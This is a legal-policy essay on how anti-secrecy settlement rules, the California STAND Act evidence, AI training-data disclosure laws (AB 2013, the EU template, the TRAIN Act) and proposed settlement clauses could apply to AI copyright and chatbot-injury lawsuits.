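| Rule | What it restricts | Copied books | A dangerous chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida's Sunshine in Litigation Act (1990) | Agreements and court orders that conceal a public hazard | Probably not covered | Probably covered once someone has been hurt |
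| Texas Rule 76a (1990) | Secrecy in state courts about matters likely to harm public health or safety | Not covered | Probably covered |
| South Carolina federal court's Rule 5.03(c) (2002) | Sealing of settlement agreements filed with that court | Covered if filed | Covered if filed |
| Federal Sunshine in Litigation bill (2011 version) | Settlement terms that hide health or safety information from the public | Not covered | Covered, but Congress did not pass it |

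Florida's act voids any part of an agreement that conceals a public hazard or information that would help people protect themselves from one. It defines a hazard as something, such as a product or procedure, that "has caused and is likely to cause injury". In *Stivers v. Ford Motor Credit* (2000), a state appeals court refused to apply the act to an alleged financial fraud. An author whose book a developer copied has lost money or control over her work, so a Florida court would probably treat her case the same way.

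The act fits suits over deaths linked to chatbots much better. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in a federal court in Florida, and the judge treated the app as a product for some of her claims. If her settlement forbids her to discuss dangers that other parents could avoid, that term may be void. A court would first have to find that the app was a hazard. Character.AI could dispute this by pointing out that it now bars minors from open-ended chats. The parties might also have agreed that another state's law governs the settlement.

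Because Florida's definition joins its two conditions with "and," the act would not clearly apply to a model that is likely to cause injury but has not yet caused any. For example, a developer's tests might show that a model gives workable instructions for making a poison, though nobody has used them. Texas' rule could cover that case because it refers to a "probable adverse effect" on health or safety.

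The Texas Supreme Court adopted Rule 76a by a one-vote margin. The rule is unusually broad because it covers unfiled settlements and discovery, though it lets the parties hide the sum paid. It exempts unfiled discovery in suits brought to protect trade secrets "or other intangible property rights", which describes a copyright suit well. The exemption hardly matters for AI copying, since only federal courts hear copyright claims and they follow their own procedural rules.

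That division also limits Florida's act. In 1992 a federal judge held that the act did not govern a protective order in federal court. *Shedding Light on Secret Settlements* (Engstrom, Engstrom and colleagues, 2025) argues that such laws should still apply to settlements, because they are contracts under state law even when they end federal cases. If this is right, Garcia could be free to describe her own experience while the protective order still barred her lawyers from releasing Character.AI's documents.

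Florida's act may matter little in practice. A state senate committee that reviewed it found that people seldom invoked it and rarely used it against private settlements. According to the RCFP guide, another part of the act voids terms that conceal settlements of claims against Florida's own government. That part would not apply to Florida's suit against OpenAI, because the state is the plaintiff, but the public hazard test might.

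South Carolina's federal judges adopted a simpler rule that bans the sealing of filed settlements, whatever the subject. Anderson (2008), in *Prepared Testimony of United States District Judge Joseph F. Anderson, Jr*, explains why he proposed it. In 1986, as a new judge, he presided over a case in which 350 people blamed toxic chemicals in a lake for their health problems. The defendant offered $3.5 million on condition that he forbid everyone to discuss the case and order the return of the alleged "smoking gun" documents. The alternative was a six-month trial. Anderson signed the order but came to doubt that decision.

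South Carolina's rule would not prevent most secret settlements. Judges can suspend it for good cause, according to SC Lawyer (2004). In *The Laudable South Carolina Court Rules Must Be Broadened* (2004), Zitrin praises the rule as a first step, but it covers only agreements filed with the court.

Members of Congress have introduced versions of the federal bill since 1993 without passing one. The 2011 version would have stopped federal judges from approving or enforcing settlement terms that restrict information about public health or safety. A later California bill on defective products and environmental dangers, which also failed, included an exception for trade secrets, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee. A similar exception could make an AI law much less useful, because developers claim that many of the facts outsiders want to know are trade secrets.

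A legislature that wanted to cover copying would have to drop the hazard test or add to it. It could, for instance, void any promise to conceal the source of works that a developer copied without permission. The rule would leave prices and technical methods private. Other owners would also learn that they might have claims, so developers would probably resist the rule strongly.

### Do these laws stop cases from settling?

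Opponents of South Carolina's rule predicted that it would flood the court with trials. Anderson told Congress in 2008 that the court had held fewer trials in the six years after the rule than in the six years before it, but he gave no counts, and the rule had been in force for slightly less than six years. Trials were also becoming rarer across the country. Anderson (2010) reported that South Carolina's largest county held just 69 civil jury trials in 2009. Parties could still settle secretly by not filing their agreement, so these figures are weak evidence of what would happen under a ban that also covered unfiled agreements.

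Since January 2019, California's STAND Act has voided settlement terms that hide the facts of a sexual harassment, sexual assault or sex discrimination claim. The parties can still conceal the settlement amount, and claimants can keep their identities private. The act covers only claims filed with a court or agency.

Engstrom and colleagues collected 262,553 civil cases filed in Los Angeles between January 2018 and July 2022, and used software to read the first page of each complaint. They found 4,483 cases of the kind the act covers. They compared these with 11,600 cases about other discrimination, such as race or age, which California did not regulate in this way until 2022, and 14,265 other employment cases.

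The study compares the change in covered cases with the change in other discrimination cases. Between 2018 and 2019, the share lasting at least 18 months rose by 7.6 percentage points among covered cases and 7.2 points among the others, so the act can account for only about 0.4 points of the increase.

| Covered cases | Level in 2018 | Change relative to other discrimination cases | Change relative to other employment cases |
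|---|---|---|---|
| New cases per month | About 90 | 7 fewer | 11 fewer |
| Share lasting at least 18 months | 40 percent | Up 0.5 points | Up 5.4 points |
| Docket entries in the first 18 months | 43.5 | 1.8 fewer | 1.9 fewer |

Only the two larger changes, the drop of 11 cases and the rise of 5.4 points, were statistically significant, and the drop was significant only by a lenient standard. The researchers also interviewed 22 lawyers. Of the 15 who gave a clear answer about settlement amounts, 14 had seen no reduction. The fifteenth, a defense lawyer, thought the act lowered payments in perhaps a tenth of cases.

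Engstrom and colleagues describe weaknesses in the evidence. Their method requires that the covered cases and the comparison cases followed similar trends before the act, but their trends in case length differed. The pandemic closed courts while many of the cases were pending, and the #MeToo movement may have led some plaintiffs to sue in 2018 instead of later. Seven interviews suggested that some lawyers were ignoring the law or trying to get around it. The court data also do not show which cases settled, so the researchers infer from the cases' length and activity that settlement did not collapse.

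Other research is more limited. Two early studies found no sign that Florida's act discouraged settlement, but they did not compare Florida with anywhere else. A study of New Mexico's law by Blair Bullock and Joni Hersch found more claims and fewer settlements. Engstrom and colleagues reply that the study's arbitration data contained only four New Mexico employment disputes from the part of 2019 before the law took effect.

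Stanford Law School's *Secret Settlement Reform* (2026) attributes the STAND Act's mild effects to its two exceptions, which let the settlement amount and the claimant's identity stay secret. It is much more critical of laws in states such as New York, which permit secrecy if the claimant prefers it, because a defendant can pressure her to say that she does. An AI law with New York's exception would do little to prevent secrecy if the claimant were a novelist who needed the money.

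The STAND results are strong evidence that some defendants will settle without secrecy, but they apply only loosely to AI developers. A harassment victim already knows most of the facts and can reveal them once the contract no longer binds her, whereas an author suing a developer usually knows only what her lawyers are allowed to tell her. A developer that copied millions of books also faces more potential plaintiffs than most employers do, so a ban on secrecy could reduce its settlement offers by more.

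### Disclosure without a lawsuit

California and the European Union require AI developers to publish details of their training data, whether or not anyone sues or settles. The proposed TRAIN Act would give American copyright owners a way to request such details from developers.

California's AB 2013 took effect on January 1, 2026. Developers of generative AI available to Californians must post a summary of their training data covering at least 12 topics. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) lists the topics, including the sources or owners of the datasets, whether the data includes copyrighted work, whether the developer bought or licensed the data, and when the developer first used it. Developers can give the number of data points as a range.

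xAI argues that the law takes its trade secrets, forces it to speak and is too vague. Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law in March 2026. Weld's *XAI Fails To Block California's Disclosure Law* (2026) reports that xAI had not shown that the law would affect its trade secrets. On free speech, Bernal found that the law probably regulates commercial speech, which gets less protection, because it helps customers choose between models. He still saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would win once there was more evidence.

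California repeated the point about customers in its July appeal brief, according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). On its page *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, the Center for AI and Digital Policy said it expected a Ninth Circuit ruling by the end of the year and noted that Anthropic and OpenAI were already working to comply. A victory on California's reasoning might not help a state that wanted more detail, because a customer choosing a chatbot may want to know whether it learned from medical journals but has less use for a list of every novel.

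The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, using a template the European Commission issued in July 2025. Providers must name large public datasets and list the top 10 percent of the domains they scraped, by amount of content taken, with a shorter list for small companies. The duty began in August 2025 for new models. Under the Act's timetable, older models have until August 2027, and the Commission could start fining providers in August 2026. Copyright owners have complained that the template is too general to show whether a developer used a particular work. No challenge comparable to xAI's appears to have produced a ruling.

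The template's ranges are very wide. The middle one for text runs from one billion to ten trillion tokens. If a book averages 100,000 tokens, the seven million pirated copies that Anthropic downloaded would total about 700 billion tokens. A developer that trained on five trillion tokens could add or remove all those books and stay in the same range.

The TRAIN Act would let a copyright owner ask a federal court clerk for a subpoena if she believes in good faith that a developer trained on her work. The developer would have to provide copies of the training material or records that identify her works. If it did not comply, courts would presume that it had copied her works. Congress has not passed the bill, and sponsors would have to reintroduce it if it does not pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

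| | AB 2013 | EU template | TRAIN Act | Discovery in *Bartz* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sources | In summary | Large public datasets and main domains | Only as needed to identify works | LibGen, PiLiMi and Books3 |
| Individual works | No | No | Those of the owner who asks | Yes |
| How the developer got them | Whether it bought or licensed the data | By category, such as scraped or licensed | No | Yes, including the use of BitTorrent |
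| Employees' messages | No | No | No | Some |
| Who learns the answer | Everyone | Everyone | Mainly the owner | Lawyers, then the public in part |

The TRAIN Act would do the most to weaken the effect of settlements. It would let an author who had never sued demand records from a developer that had settled with everyone else. But she would have to swear to use the records only to protect her own rights, so the public might learn little from them.

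None of the three would necessarily have revealed the downloads for which Anthropic paid $1.5 billion. They concern data used to train models, but Judge Alsup ruled against Anthropic over pirated books it kept in a central library. If Anthropic's statement about its commercial models is true, the company could have described their training data accurately without mentioning LibGen or PiLiMi. AB 2013 might cover more because it refers to data used in a system's "development", but Bernal deferred deciding what that word means. The EU template may also not cover music generators such as Suno's, since the Commission's guidelines focus on models that produce language, images or video.

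Disclosure laws can help people work out where to look, and they apply to developers that nobody has sued. But they don't subject a company's answers to questioning under oath or reveal what its employees knew.

### Model clauses for an AI settlement

Defendants in the tobacco and opioid settlements agreed to publish their documents. The following terms adapt that idea to a copyright settlement. They are written for a case in which the developer has finished most of its discovery and will delete pirated files, as Anthropic agreed to do.

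1. The developer will publish a searchable list of every copyrighted work the parties identified in the datasets covered by this agreement. The list will give the dataset in which each work appeared and the year the developer acquired it.
2. Before deleting a covered file, the developer will give a neutral custodian an index entry with the file's name, size, source, download date and cryptographic hash, and the training datasets into which the developer copied it. The custodian will publish the index and the developer's certificate of deletion.
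3. The parties will not file a dismissal until the court has ruled on all pending sealing motions and they have filed the public versions. Neither side will argue that the settlement makes those rulings unnecessary.
4. The developer will give the custodian all unprivileged documents it produced about acquiring, selecting and testing training data. The custodian will publish each document one year after the settlement takes effect or three years after the document's date, whichever is later. An independent reviewer may postpone publication by up to two years if the developer proves a specific competitive harm.
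5. The reviewer will redact personal data and details that would help someone break into the developer's systems, defeat its safeguards or build a weapon. The custodian will publish a reason for each redaction, and anyone may ask the court to review it.

The list in the first clause would cover more books than the one in *Bartz*, which includes only those that met the class criteria. Owners of the other books would learn that they might have claims, so a developer would offer less money or insist on a larger class so that the settlement covered those owners too. If the two sides could not agree, they could publish a list of only the works in the class. That would add little to the cost, because the administrator needs such a list anyway. The administrator's estimated bill in *Bartz*, for everything from notices to payments, was about $15 million.

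At 500 bytes per entry, an index of seven million files would take up about 3.5 gigabytes, which fits on a small memory stick. A cryptographic hash is a short code computed from a file's contents, and changing the file changes the code. If an expert later found a book elsewhere with the same hash, she could be confident that it was identical to the copy the developer had deleted. The shadow libraries' own catalogs are already public and the index contains no text, which should ease any worry among authors that it would lead readers to pirated books. A greater risk is that the developer leaves entries out, so the plaintiffs' experts should check a sample of the files against the index before the developer deletes them.

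The main drawback of the clause on sealing is delay, since judges have other cases and reviewing hundreds of redactions can take months. The developer could pay the settlement money into a separate account in the meantime to protect it. The parties need to wait until the review is over to file the dismissal, because filing it would end the case. Even then, a judge could keep discovery filings sealed because of the settlement, as Martínez-Olguín did in *Bartz*.

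If a settlement took effect in July 2026, the fourth clause would require the custodian to publish a June 2021 memo in July 2027 and an August 2025 memo in August 2028. Three years is a reasonable delay in this industry. The judge in the opioid cases saw no competitive risk in market data older than that, and Martínez-Olguín considered an Anthropic memo old after two years. The developer can waive confidentiality for its own documents, but the custodian would need permission to publish contracts and letters that other companies had marked confidential.

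Reviewing 300,000 pages at one page a minute would take 5,000 hours, or $1 million at $200 an hour. Running an archive for ten years would cost about $10 million, based on the roughly $1 million a year that the tobacco companies paid for the Minneapolis depository. If the *Bartz* class had paid that from its fund, it would have cost about $21 per listed book, out of roughly $3,000 before fees. It would be simpler for the developer to pay, because some authors would object even to that amount, and a judge would have to decide whether it was fair to charge them for something that mainly benefits other people.

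A developer could also argue that employees who expect publication will stop writing down their doubts, as the tobacco companies' later policies suggest. The three-year delay may reduce the effect but won't remove it. But employees at a company facing dozens of lawsuits already know that opposing lawyers may read their messages.

Disclosure rules should include a narrow exception for security, because publishing the exact prompts that defeated a chatbot's safeguards could help people misuse models still in service. The custodian could withhold the prompts and still publish the date of the test, the failure rate and what managers decided to do about the failures. In a suit over a child's death, the family should decide whether anyone may publish the child's conversations.

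A plaintiff who can't win all five clauses should prioritize the index and the sealing rulings. Once the developer deletes the files or the parties dismiss the case, outsiders may have no practical way to recover what was lost. Internal documents are less urgent if the settlement also requires the developer to preserve them, because a later plaintiff or a state could still demand them.
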